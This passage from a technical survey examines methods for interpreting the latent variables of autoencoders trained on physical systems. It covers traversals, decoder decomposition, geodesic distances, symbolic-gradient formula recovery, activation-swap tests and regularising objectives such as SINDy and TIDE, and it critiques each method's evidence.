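The tests in the last section all began with a named quantity, such as an angle, a vortex or a gravitational force. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, distinguishes these checks, which are often easy, from discovering a concept that nobody has listed beforehand, which is very hard in general. For example, probing the pendulum code for the angle tells us nothing about a quantity that nobody thought to probe for.

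Researchers can study an unnamed latent variable by changing it and seeing how the decoder's output changes, or by differentiating the encoder to see which changes in the observation affect the variable. The two approaches can give different answers for the same variable, even in a perfect autoencoder.

### Changing one variable and decoding

The simplest decoder method is latent traversal, which varies one latent variable from the lowest to the highest value it took in the data, keeps the others fixed, and decodes the resulting codes. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) applied this method to photographs of lemons sorted by quality. As one latent variable went from −3.75 to 3.64, the zoom level of the decoded images changed. Nobody had to suspect zoom beforehand. The finding was useful because a classifier could use zoom to predict the quality labels without learning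 anything about the fruit.

Inspecting images by eye works for ten latent variables but not for hundreds. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024), which concerns images for self-driving cars, describes an automatic version. It shifts variable $j$ by two standard deviations $\sigma_j$ in each direction and subtracts the decoded images:

$$D(z + 2\sigma_j e_j) - D(z - 2\sigma_j e_j)$$

Here $D$ is the decoder and $e_j$ is the unit step along variable $j$. If a variable has no effect on the decoder's output, the difference image is blank.

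The effect of traversing one latent variable depends on the other variables in the code. In the pendulum code $(\theta, v)$ with $v = \omega + c\sin\theta$, the first latent variable is exactly the angle. But $\omega = v - c\sin\theta$, so changing $\theta$ at constant $v$ also changes the angular velocity, and the traversal makes $\theta$ look like a mixture of the two. Changing $v$ at constant $\theta$ changes only the angular velocity, so $v$ looks like angular velocity alone, although its value also depends on the angle. The traversal is therefore misleading about both variables, even with a perfect decoder. The encoder shows the correct dependence here, because changing only the angular velocity changes only $v$, while changing only the angle changes both latent variables.

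Traversals also mislead when the latent variables are statistically dependent. Suppose the codes of a periodic flow lie on a circle of radius 1. Starting from the code $(0, 1)$, a traversal of the first variable reaches $(1, 1)$. Each variable is within its own range, but this code lies 1.41 from the center, and no training flow had a code near it. A traversal follows a straight line, which meets the circle at two points at most, so nearly every image in the traversal is an extrapolation.

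A VAE's prior is supposed to reduce this problem by filling the latent space evenly, but *dpVAEs* (2019) describes remaining pockets of low probability where traversals produce poor images. Its traversals of face images run five standard deviations in each direction. If a variable follows a bell curve, fewer than one value in a million lies that far out. One partial check is to encode each decoded image again. If the new code is far from the original, the decoder's output is not reliable evidence about the variable.

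A traversal may also be easy to interpret because the model was given the relevant factor during training. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) compares three methods on galaxy images. The clearest traversals came from a VAE with some latent variables guided by known factors such as the galaxy's radius. The traversals of a β-VAE, which had no such guidance, were more entangled.

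### Linking latent variables to flow structures

Fluid dynamicists can compare the decoder's output with patterns they already use. Mo, Traverso and Magri (2024), in *Decoder decomposition for the analysis of the latent space of nonlinear autoencoders*, write each decoded flow as a weighted sum of the POD modes of the training data. The weight $B_j$ of mode $j$ then depends only on the latent variables. They measure how much latent variable $z_i$ contributes to mode $j$ by its average rate of change:

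$$\epsilon_{i,j} = \frac{\int \left|\partial B_j/\partial z_i\right|\,dz_1\cdots dz_n}{\int dz_1\cdots dz_n}$$

In practice, they estimate the derivative at each observed code by taking a small step to either side, then average the estimates over the data. These steps stay much closer to the training range than a traversal does.

Their first test was a simulated wake behind a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100. Its POD modes come in pairs. The leading pair oscillates at the frequency at which the cylinder sheds vortices, and the next pair at twice that frequency. Mo and colleagues compared autoencoders with different latent dimensions:

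| Latent variables | Behavior over time | Interpretation by Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not smooth, with high frequencies that the flow does not have | unphysical: the variable approximates an angle that jumps at the end of each cycle |
| 2 | a circle, traced at the shedding frequency | physical: the decoder adds the higher frequencies itself |
| 3 | the shedding frequency and its double; two variables contribute equally to the first six modes | redundant: two variables carry the same information |

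Two latent variables gave a much lower error than one, but adding a third made little difference, so researchers could not have detected the redundant variable from the error. Mo and colleagues recommend choosing the latent dimension that gives the fewest frequency peaks without losing accuracy. Comparing frequencies has the advantage of requiring only the data's spectrum and no theory of the flow. It detects artifacts but does not show what a variable means, since any linear mixture of the two variables on the circle also oscillates at the shedding frequency.

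The equal contributions are weaker evidence of redundancy. For example, if $B_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $B_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, both latent variables contribute equally to both modes, but neither can be dropped. Comparing the errors with two and three variables is a better test.

The contributions are also partly arbitrary when the codes form a circle. For example, the functions $z_1$ and $z_1(z_1^2+z_2^2)$ are equal everywhere on the circle, so training cannot distinguish them, but at the code $(1,0)$ their derivatives with respect to $z_1$ are 1 and 3. Mo and colleagues found that one variable in the two-variable network mainly represented the pair of modes at twice the shedding frequency. That result may depend on how the decoder behaves off the circle. Mo and colleagues also note that the physical meaning of the variables may change with the random seed.

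#### Wind-tunnel data

Their second test used 420,000 snapshots of pressure, recorded by 64 sensors on the rear face of a blunt body in a wind tunnel. Earlier work had identified three motions by their frequencies: vortex shedding, a pulsation of the vortex core, and a very slow rotation of the whole wake. Mo and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 28 latent variables, the number at which the error stopped falling. Its error was about the same as that of POD with 30 modes.

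Two of the 28 latent variables contributed most to the two leading modes, which contain the shedding and the slow rotation. Mo and colleagues set the other 26 to zero and decoded the result. The output kept the shedding and rotation frequencies but lost the pulsation frequency, and two modes contained more than 99% of its energy.

This experiment changes the code and runs the decoder, so it is evidence that the network uses those two variables for vortex shedding. The missing pulsation is better evidence than the concentration of energy, because an output that depends on only two inputs will often vary in only a few ways. The method could not separate the shedding from the slow rotation, because both belong to the same pair of modes. It connects an unnamed variable to a set of patterns, but a specialist still has to know what the patterns are.

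Mo and colleagues also found that a lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean that an added latent variable represents another motion. Adding a third latent variable improved the reconstruction of the wind-tunnel data, but they got a similar improvement by keeping the two-variable network's codes and training a new decoder with about twice as many parameters. The third variable had probably compensated for a decoder that was too small.

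### The code as a curved surface

A nonlinear decoder traces out a curved surface in the space of all flow fields. Magri and Doan (2022), in *On interpretability and proper latent decomposition of autoencoders*, treat the latent variables as coordinates on this surface, much as latitude and longitude are coordinates on a globe. Let $\tilde q$ be the decoded flow. The effect of a small change in $z_i$ is the vector $\partial\tilde q/\partial z_i$, and the inner products of these vectors form the metric tensor:

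$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial \tilde q}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde q}{\partial z_j}$$

This is the matrix $J^\top J$ that defines the invariant distance between codes. For a decoder with a single layer, $\tilde q_s = f\big(\sum_k T_{sk}z_k\big)$, it becomes

$$G_{ij} = \sum_s (f'_s)^2\, T_{si}\,T_{sj}$$

where $T$ holds the decoder's weights and $f'_s$ is the slope of the activation function at output $s$. A diagonal entry measures how strongly one variable changes the flow, and an off-diagonal entry measures how far the effects of two variables overlap. Because the slopes depend on the code, the same step in a latent variable can have a large effect on one flow and almost none on another. A traversal that starts from a single flow may therefore be a poor guide to the variable's effect elsewhere.

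Magri and Doan use this geometry to propose proper latent decomposition, a version of POD that stays on the surface. It starts from the point with the smallest total squared distance to the data, measured along the surface. It then projects the data onto the flat plane that touches the surface at that point, finds the principal components in this plane, and maps them back to the surface as shortest paths. An advantage over POD is that points on the decoded surface should be possible flows if the surface matches the set of states the flow visits. POD's average and modes need not be possible flows. The average of a cylinder wake, for instance, has no vortices moving downstream and never occurs.

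That condition is hard to meet. *Proper Latent Decomposition* (2024) presents results for a laminar wake with two latent variables and for a turbulent flow, including decoded flow fields along the shortest paths. The states of a periodic wake form a loop within the two-dimensional surface, so the mean may fall inside the loop, where the flow never goes. If the surface is restricted to the loop, the mean may not be unique. For example, when the data cover a circle evenly, every point on it has the same total squared distance to the data. Magri and Doan acknowledge that means on curved surfaces may not be unique but expect this to be rare in high-dimensional turbulence.

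The shortest paths do not depend on the choice of latent variables, an advantage over traversing one latent axis. But like POD, the method still ranks directions by how much the flow varies along them, and a direction of large variation may combine several physical causes.

#### Distances instead of coordinates

*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* argues that scientists often need only the relations between codes, because specialists rarely assign meaning to individual latent variables. However, two trainings on the same gene-activity data found similar clusters of cells but placed them at different distances from each other. A biologist who used these distances to judge how closely the cell types are related would reach a different conclusion from each training.

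The proposed remedy is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between two codes after decoding:

$$d(z_a, z_b) = \min_{\gamma}\int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^{\top} J^{\top}J\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt$$

Here $\gamma$ is a path from $z_a$ to $z_b$, and $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at each point on the path. The paper proves that two models that fit the same distribution give the same geodesic distances if their decoders trace out the same surface and neither decoder maps two different codes to the same output. Ordinary VAEs may violate the second condition.

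To test this, the researchers trained 30 networks from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across networks by its mean. By this measure, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances, both for handwritten digits, where the decoder met the conditions, and for photographs of faces, where it might not have. The difference was large compared with its statistical uncertainty (a $t$-statistic of −8.6 for the digits and −22.3 for the faces). However, geodesic distances take more computation, because each needs its own optimization and the researchers trained eight decoders per network to account for uncertainty.

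The paper suggests that units of measurement make it easier to choose how to compare observations. Mechanics sometimes offers a natural choice. Lepri, Bacciu and Della Santina (2023), in *Neural Autoencoder-Based Structure-Preserving Model Order Reduction and Control Design*, compressed the positions of about 200 masses connected by springs into five latent variables. If $M$ is the matrix of masses, the kinetic energy in terms of the latent variables is

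$$K = \tfrac12\,\dot z^{\top}\left(J^{\top} M J\right)\dot z$$

The kinetic energy is computed from the squared speed along the decoded surface, weighted by mass. It has the same value under any smooth invertible change of the latent variables, even though none of the five variables has a name. But it describes the whole state of the system, so it does not help to interpret any single variable.

### Recovering a formula from its gradients

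Symbolic regression can fit a formula to a latent variable directly, but the variable may be a complicated function of a simple quantity. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, have a way around this. Suppose a neuron computes $f(x) = \varphi(g(x))$, where $g$ has a short formula and $\varphi$ is an unknown invertible function. By the chain rule,

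$$\nabla f(x) = \varphi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x)$$

At each input, $\varphi'(g(x))$ is just a number, so the two gradients lie along the same line. Scaling both to length 1 removes $\varphi$, except for its sign, which the formula can absorb. Patel and Wetzel therefore use a genetic algorithm to search for a formula $T$ that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{\nabla T(x_i)}{\|\nabla T(x_i)\|} - \frac{\nabla f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|}\right\|^2$$

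For example, suppose a particle on a spring has energy $E = \tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12v^2$ and the neuron outputs $E^3$. At $x=1$ and $v=2$, the neuron's gradient is $(18.75,\ 37.5)$ and the gradient of $x^2+v^2=2E$ is $(2,\ 4)$. Scaled to unit length, both are about $(0.45,\ 0.89)$, so the search can find the energy without fitting the cube.

Patel and Wetzel tested the method on Siamese networks, which learn to give similar codes to related inputs and different codes to unrelated ones. Each training example has an anchor, a related input and an unrelated input. For a moving particle, the related input is another moment on the same trajectory, so the network can succeed by encoding a quantity that stays constant along the trajectory. For matrices, the related input is the same matrix in a different basis. The final code was a single number. These are six of the twelve experiments, with some formulas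 simplified. The 2×2 matrices have $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row:

| Data | Known quantity | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 matrices | trace, $a+d$ | $(a+d)/(-0.878)$ |
| 2×2 matrices with equal traces | determinant, $ad-bc$ | $bc-ad$ |
| Particle on a spring | energy, $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2$ | $v^2+x^2$ |
| Particle on a stiffening spring | energy, $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14x^4$ | $v^2+x^2+0.513x^4$ |
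| Particle attracted to a center | angular momentum, $xv_y-yv_x$ | $yv_x-xv_y$ |
| Events in spacetime | interval, $t^2-x^2-y^2-z^2$ | $x^2+y^2+z^2-t^2$ |

Each formula matches the known quantity almost exactly, apart from a constant factor or sign, which the method cannot determine. The networks had encoded most of the quantities nonlinearly, so a direct linear comparison would have missed them.

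The network did not learn the determinant until the researchers held the trace fixed. A change of basis preserves both quantities, but the network learned the trace first because it is linear in the matrix entries and therefore easy to learn. When every matrix in the data had the same trace, the trace no longer helped to tell matrices apart, and the network learned the determinant. Patel and Wetzel suggest repeating this step to find further quantities one by one. Each repetition requires data in which the quantities already found are held constant, which is easy to generate with a simulator but may be hard to produce in a laboratory.

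#### Where the known answer still helped

The search returns a list of formulas of increasing complexity and accuracy. Patel and Wetzel used the known answer to choose which one to report, picking the closest match. They note that the correct formula often came at the steepest drop in error along the list. This rule could also be used for an unknown quantity, but it could pick the wrong formula. In some cases, the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, which they corrected by sampling a wider range of inputs. Without the answer, they might have mistaken the polynomial for the correct formula.

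The method also needs inputs that make sense in a formula. The networks in these experiments received between two and sixteen numbers, such as positions and velocities. For the pendulum video, the formula would have to combine tens of thousands of pixel values.

Wetzel proves that two functions with the same normalized gradients are invertible functions of each other if they are smooth and the data fill a bounded region without holes. One further condition is necessary. If a particle can be trapped in either of two valleys, a neuron could output the energy in the left valley and a distorted version of the energy in the right one, with the two joining smoothly at the top of the ridge. Its normalized gradients would match those of the energy everywhere, yet its output would carry some information about which valley the particle is in. A Siamese network might well learn such a function, because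 it helps tell trajectories apart. Patel and Wetzel mention that the search could return a formula that matches only piecewise, but they did not observe this.

#### Neurons that mix two concepts

The method assumes that a neuron encodes one scalar concept. If a latent variable mixes two concepts, $z = h(g_1, g_2)$, its gradient is

$$\nabla z = \frac{\partial h}{\partial g_1}\nabla g_1 + \frac{\partial h}{\partial g_2}\nabla g_2$$

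If a latent variable $z$ mixes two concepts $g_1$ and $g_2$, its gradient is generally parallel to neither $\nabla g_1$ nor $\nabla g_2$, so a search for formulas whose gradients are parallel to $\nabla z$ cannot find either concept. It may find the mixture if the mixture has a short formula, such as the sum of two energies. But if the network distorts each concept separately, as in $z = \varphi_1(g_1)+\varphi_2(g_2)$, the formula would have to include $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, because scaling the gradient removes only a function applied to the whole mixture. Mixtures are normal in an autoencoder with several latent variables, since the reconstruction loss does not penalize them.

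If two latent variables are an invertible mixture of $g_1$ and $g_2$, their gradients span the same plane as $\nabla g_1$ and $\nabla g_2$, so one could search for formulas whose gradients lie in that plane. But every function of $g_1$ and $g_2$ has such a gradient, so the search would still have to use formula length to choose among them.

### Does the model use the quantity?

Even a correct formula for a neuron does not show that the rest of the network depends on that neuron. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) presents a test of whether networks that predict a system's next state use conserved quantities, such as energy.

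They fit a linear probe that predicts the quantity $\phi$ from a hidden layer $h$, and take the probe's direction $\hat u$, scaled to length 1. Then they take two states, a target $s$ and a donor $s'$, and replace the target's component along $\hat u$ with the donor's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(s) + \hat u\left(\hat u^\top h(s') - \hat u^\top h(s)\right)$$

They run the rest of the network for one step and record the change $\Delta g$ in some number computed from the output. Over many pairs, their measure of use is the correlation

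$$\tau = \text{corr}(\Delta g, \Delta\phi), \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

If the output depends on the quantity, the output should follow the donor's value and $\tau$ should be close to 1. If the network does not use the direction, $\tau$ should be close to 0. The controls were the same swap with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled values.

They ran the test on the network's own prediction and on a new output, trained on the frozen hidden layer to predict the conserved quantity or an equivalent. For the pendulum, the new output predicted the highest angle of the swing.

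| System | Quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$, own prediction | $\tau$, new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a center | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planetary orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B on fluid flow | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a pretrained model with 158 million parameters that predicts the solutions of differential equations. In every case, a probe could recover the quantity, but swapping it barely changed the network's prediction. This makes physical sense because a pendulum's angle and angular velocity determine its next state, so a network that has both can predict that state without the energy.

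The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liao and Cao trained the new output to give the energy, or its equivalent, from a layer that contains the energy in linear form. It would be surprising if the output did not depend on the direction that encodes it. The result shows that another task could use this information, but leaves open whether the original network does.

The values near zero also need careful interpretation. If $g$ is a signed quantity such as the next angular velocity, more energy should raise it when the pendulum swings to the right and lower it when it swings to the left. These effects could cancel in the correlation even if the network used the energy. A network may also store copies of a quantity along several directions, as the video models of Joseph and colleagues did, so changing one copy may have little effect. Liao and Cao found that the swap still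 had no effect when they replaced up to 16 directions at once, which makes copies a less likely explanation.

Quantities that are linear in the output cause the opposite problem. Linear momentum, for example, is a weighted sum of the velocities the network predicts, so changing the momentum direction alters the output whether or not the network represents momentum as a separate quantity. Liao and Cao report such cases separately.

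Their final experiment checked whether the test predicts how well a model handles new kinds of data. They trained twelve models on a task that a model could solve either with the right quantity or with a shortcut that worked only on the training data. A probe recovered the right quantity from all twelve with an $R^2$ of 1.00. On new kinds of data, six of the models failed, with an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six reached 1.00. The difference between the two values of $\tau$ was −0.13 in the models that failed and 0.66 in those that succeeded, and it correlated with accuracy on the new data at 0.97 across all twelve. That correlation mostly reflects the contrast between two groups of six on a task built to contain a shortcut, and the test has not yet been tried on a large model's real task. The experiment does show that a probe can recover the same quantity equally well from two networks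 that behave very differently when conditions change.

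## Which training objectives favour interpretable variables without supplying the answer?

Probes, traversals and swaps examine a network after training, but a scientist can also change the training itself by adding a loss term that penalises some codes more than others. A theorem by Locatello and colleagues shows that some built-in preference is unavoidable, but that preference need not specify a physical quantity such as an angle or a pressure. Researchers have tried general preferences for latent variables that are uncorrelated, obey short equations, change smoothly in time or serve separate tasks.

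### Uncorrelated variables

Fluid dynamicists often use the β-VAE because its latent variables tend to come out nearly uncorrelated, but the weight β can be hard to set. Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, compared it with two ordinary autoencoders that penalize the overlap between latent variables directly. Let $E$ be the mean squared reconstruction error, $n$ the number of latent variables, $Z$ the table of codes for a batch of observations and $R$ the table of correlations between the latent variables. The three losses are

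$$\begin{aligned} \text{β-VAE:}\quad & E + \beta\, D_{KL} \\ \text{orthogonal autoencoder:}\quad & E + \tfrac{\lambda}{n^2}\,\|Z^\top Z - I\|_F^2 \\ \text{uncorrelated autoencoder:}\quad & E + \tfrac{\nu}{n^2}\,\|R - I\|_F^2 \end{aligned}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. All three rest on the assumption that separate causes in the data do not vary together.

Schwarz and colleagues ran their industrial test on ditching, the emergency landing of an aircraft on water. A simulator computed the water loads on the fuselage of an aircraft about the size of an Airbus A320 in 323 landings with different starting velocities. The networks compressed images of these loads into ten latent variables. They measured the correlation remaining between these variables by the determinant of the correlation matrix $R$, which is 1 when no two variables are correlated and 0 when one of them is a linear combination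 of the others.

Without a penalty, the determinant was 0.014. The uncorrelated autoencoder raised it to almost 1 at every weight $\nu$ of $10^{-5}$ or more, and also had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods. The orthogonal autoencoder mostly reached about 0.9. The β-VAE exceeded 0.9 at β = $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, but fell below 0.7 at $10^{-7}$ and did not learn to reconstruct the loads at larger β. A good value of β does not carry over from one paper to the next. Schwarz and colleagues found that an earlier group's value of $10^{-3}$ was half as strong as their own, because that group had divided the divergence by the number of latent variables.

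In the uncorrelated autoencoder, one latent variable controlled the late phase of the landing, when the load forms a narrow crescent, and another controlled the first impact and the spread of the load just after it. Schwarz and colleagues confirmed this by setting each variable to zero in turn and decoding. Without the late-phase variable, the network reconstructed the 16th time step badly and the 10th almost as well as before. Without the impact variable, the opposite happened. This is good evidence that the decoder uses the two variables at different times. But a phase is a stretch of time rather than a physical quantity, and other variables covered more than one phase. For example, one variable produced the loads of the final phase when negative and those of an early phase when positive.

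Zero correlation is also a weak condition. Even the code of sums and differences has a determinant of exactly 1 if the original quantities are independent and have equal variance. For ten latent variables, the correlation penalty imposes 45 conditions, one for each pair, which leaves 65 of the 110 numbers in an affine map free. The orthogonality penalty also sets the size of each variable, which leaves 55 free.

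Uncorrelated variables can still be redundant. If an angle $\phi$ takes all values equally often, then $\cos\phi$, $\cos 2\phi$ and $\cos 3\phi$ are uncorrelated, although all three depend only on $\phi$. This may be why the ditching code needed so many active variables. If the landings differ only in two starting velocities, just three numbers determine every image: those velocities and the time.

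Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether the penalties switch off unneeded variables. They used a periodic flow past two flat plates, for which two latent variables are enough, and gave the networks ten. The uncorrelated autoencoder kept two variables clearly active at $\nu$ = 1 and 0.1 but four at 0.01, so the count depends partly on the penalty weight. The orthogonal autoencoder did not single out two variables. Its penalty pushes all variables towards the same size, whereas correlation does not depend on size, so the uncorrelated autoencoder can shrink a variable without increasing its penalty. In the β-VAE, a latent variable with one of the largest divergences had almost no effect on the output, so a large divergence does not show that the decoder uses a variable.

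### Short equations

Statistical penalties ignore the order of the observations. The SINDy autoencoder of Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, relies on that order. It assumes that some code $z$ has a short equation of motion. Let $\Theta(z)$ be the library of candidate terms, $\Xi$ the table of its coefficients, $J_e$ and $J_d$ the derivatives of encoder and decoder, and a dot the rate of change in time. The loss is

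$$\|x - d(z)\|^2 + \lambda_1\|\dot x - J_d\,\Theta(z)\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_2\|J_e\dot x - \Theta(z)\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1$$

The training objective adds three terms to the reconstruction error. Two measure the equation's error in predicting changes in the data and in the code, and the third, the sum of the absolute coefficients, pushes the coefficients toward zero. Every 500 passes through the data, the training procedure permanently deletes coefficients smaller than 0.1 in magnitude.

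Champion and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos with three variables and seven terms. They hid the variables in observations of 128 numbers, each a sum of six fixed patterns with the variables and their cubes as amplitudes. The table shows the true equations, the equations learned in the training run they selected, and those learned equations after a change of variables.

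| Rate of change | True system | Learned code | Learned code, new variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\dot z_1$ | $-10z_1 + 10z_2$ | $-10.0z_1 - 10.9z_2$ | $-10.0z_1 + 10.0z_2$ |
| $\dot z_2$ | $28z_1 - z_2 - z_1z_3$ | $-0.9z_2 + 9.6z_1z_3$ | $27.7z_1 - 0.9z_2 - 5.5z_1z_3$ |
| $\dot z_3$ | $-2.67z_3 + z_1z_2$ | $-7.1 - 2.7z_3 - 3.1z_1z_2$ | $-2.7z_3 + 5.5z_1z_2$ |

The new variables differ from the learned ones in scale, in the sign of $z_2$ and in the zero point of $z_3$. Dividing all three by the same constant would turn the factor of 5.5 into 1 without changing the other coefficients.

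The number of terms cannot determine these properties. Scaling a variable multiplies coefficients but neither adds nor removes a term. Reversing the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ together leaves the Lorenz equations exactly as they were. A shift can also leave the count unchanged. If we write $z_3 = w + 28$, the true equations become

$$\dot z_2 = -z_2 - z_1w, \qquad \dot w = -2.67w + z_1z_2 - 74.7$$

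The term $28z_1$ is gone and a constant has appeared, so there are still seven terms. The network found this version. In the units of the Lorenz system, the network's third variable is zero where the true one is about 28.

A preference for short equations rules out many mixtures. For instance, replacing $z_1$ with $z_1 + z_2$ would raise the number of terms from seven to eleven. In this respect the method is stricter than a penalty on correlation.

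Training did not always find the short form. Ten runs that differed only in random starting weights produced two models with seven terms, two with ten, one with eleven and five with fifteen or more. All ten models left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, and those with ten terms had the lowest error. Champion and colleagues chose among the models with the fewest terms, so the Lorenz form resulted from their selection rule as well as the loss.

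Their pendulum test determined more about the variable. From simulated video, a network with one latent variable recovered $\ddot z = -\sin z$ in five of ten runs. This equation fixes the variable's scale, because if the latent variable were $z = \alpha\theta$, the equation would be $\ddot z = -\alpha\sin(z/\alpha)$, and the library contains no such term unless $\alpha$ is 1 or −1. The variable therefore has to be the angle in radians, apart from its sign and zero point. This works only because the library included a sine, which gave the method substantial prior information about pendulums.

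The method needs accurate rates of change, and noise makes these hard to estimate. Ding therefore adds a network that learns the noise in each measurement as an unknown. After subtracting the noise, a single learned law of motion must predict the measurements several steps forward and backward in time. Ding tested this on one Lorenz trajectory of 30,000 steps:

| Noise | Reconstruction error | Error in rates of change of the data | Error in rates of change of the code |
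|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.012 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.101 | 0.062 |
| 15% | 0.024 | 0.158 | 0.084 |

All the errors are relative. The learned equations had the right seven terms, and multiplying every latent variable by about 5.4 roughly gives the Lorenz equations, with the worst coefficient at 0.78 instead of 1. Ding gives a different change of variables, with the same constants as in the 2019 paper, but it would give four of the seven coefficients the wrong sign. The data appear to be the three Lorenz variables plus noise, without being converted into 128 numbers, so the test is better evidence of robustness to noise than of the ability to find hidden coordinates.

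### Few variables that change smoothly

Chen and colleagues included no term for interpretability in Neural State Variables, their method for video. Both of its networks minimize only squared error, and the only preference built into the method is for as few latent variables as the system needs. They did use some mechanics to find that number, rounding the estimated dimension to the nearest even integer because positions and velocities come in pairs.

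A small code made long predictions more stable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly fed a network its own predictions for a double pendulum, codes of 64 or 8,192 numbers soon led to blurred or empty frames. With a four-variable code, the arms stayed visible for much longer because errors could not push the code to values that correspond to no real state. The four-variable code was less accurate over a single step, so they used a larger code for most steps and the small one every few steps to correct the prediction.

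Stability did not make the variables simple. A five-layer network recovered the two angles from the four variables with errors of about 10 degrees, and the angular velocities with errors of about 88 and 127 degrees per second. The first four principal components of the 64-number code gave errors of about 17 degrees for the angles, and about 197 and 322 degrees per second for the angular velocities.

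Zhang and colleagues kept the two stages but replaced the autoencoders with a network called TIDE. They argue that the variables people find meaningful tend to represent the system accurately, have simple equations and change smoothly. TIDE's loss accordingly combines the objective of a β-VAE with a term for predicting the next code, using a network of only three layers, and a penalty on roughness:

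$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{4} 5^k\,\big|\bar z^{(k)}\big|\right]$$

Here $\bar z$ is a latent variable rescaled to a fixed range so that the network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the variable. The first difference $\bar z^{(1)}$ is the change from one frame to the next, the second is the change in that change, and so on. For a variable that oscillates by $q$ radians per frame, the $k$-th term is roughly proportional to $(5q)^k$. Doubling the frequency multiplies the four terms by about 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the penalty falls mostly on fast oscillations. This approach relies on the camera recording frames fast enough that the true state changes little between them.

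Zhang and colleagues compared TIDE with the earlier method on its nine videos:

| Video | True dimension | Estimate, Chen and colleagues' method | Estimate, TIDE | Roughness, Chen and colleagues' method | Roughness, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 94.9 | 1.2 |
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 438.1 | 2.5 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 177.8 | 1.1 |
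| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 | 52.0 | 1.8 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 | 35.6 | 4.9 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 3.86 | 4.26 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 4.29 | 3.60 | 83.3 | 3.8 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 5.05 | 4.99 | 158.6 | 27.0 |
| Fire | unknown | 10.39 | 8.01 | 415.5 | 54.7 |

TIDE's estimates are clearly better for the double and the elastic pendulum. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothness penalty, but they also used a different algorithm to estimate the dimension, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. For the videos whose true dimension is unknown, nobody can say which estimate is right. For the fire, Yu and colleagues report 24.3 and call this a near-perfect match to a true value of 24, which they take from Chen's work. However, Chen and colleagues say they cannot give the true dimension of such systems.

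The roughness scores show only that the penalty worked, since TIDE minimizes roughness and the other method does not. The comparison with known physical quantities is a better test. TIDE raised the mutual information from 0.30 to 0.44 on circular motion and from 0.48 to 0.68 on the single pendulum. On the elastic and double pendulums, the gain was smaller than the spread between repetitions. The error of the best short formula changed much more, falling from 0.20–0.34 to 0.012 or less on all four systems. So smoothness seems to have changed the form of the code more than its content.

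Zhang and colleagues supplied part of the answer by setting the number of latent variables to the true dimension where it was available. The physical comparisons therefore do not depend on the estimates in the table.

Smoothness also leaves most reparameterizations free, because any smooth function of smooth variables is smooth. A linear mixture of angle and angular velocity would pass, and so would the pendulum variable $\omega + c\sin\theta$. For the double pendulum, with arm angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the fitted formula for the first latent variable was

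$$z_0 = \left(0.2\sin(\theta_1 - 0.34) + 0.47\right)\sin(\theta_1 - 0.17) + 0.047\left(\sin(\theta_1 + 0.6) + 1\right)\sin(\theta_2 - 0.28) - 0.67$$

The first angle moves $z_0$ over a range of about 0.9, while the second moves it by at most 0.09 in either direction. So $z_0$ depends mainly on the first arm, which is a gain in separation, but it isn't that arm's angle.

Yu and colleagues added a penalty that favours stability. It is positive whenever the quantity $V = \|Wz\|^2$, where $W$ is a matrix, grows from one predicted step to the next. Averaged over six systems, it reduced the error of long predictions from 0.061 to 0.042 and raised the mutual information from 0.80 to 0.84. But the penalty does not suit every system. A frictionless pendulum returns to its starting state after each swing, so $V$ can avoid growing only if it stays constant, which forces the codes onto an ellipse. The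 angle and angular velocity of a wide swing do not trace an ellipse, so the penalty would push the network away from them.

### Variables for separate tasks

Poulsen Nautrup et al. (2022), in *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, argue that position and velocity are good variables because each is useful on its own in some experiments. Their sum and difference would hold the same information, but almost no experiment needs the sum alone. In the paper's setup, one agent knows the whole system and must send other agents only what their experiments require.

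The network has one encoder and a decoder for each experiment $i$. A filter $\varphi_i$ lets only some latent variables through to decoder $i$, and a global filter $\varphi_E$ limits the total number. Ignoring the weights of the terms, training minimizes

$$\sum_i (a_i - a_i^*)^2 + \dim(\varphi_E) + \sum_i \dim(\varphi_i)$$

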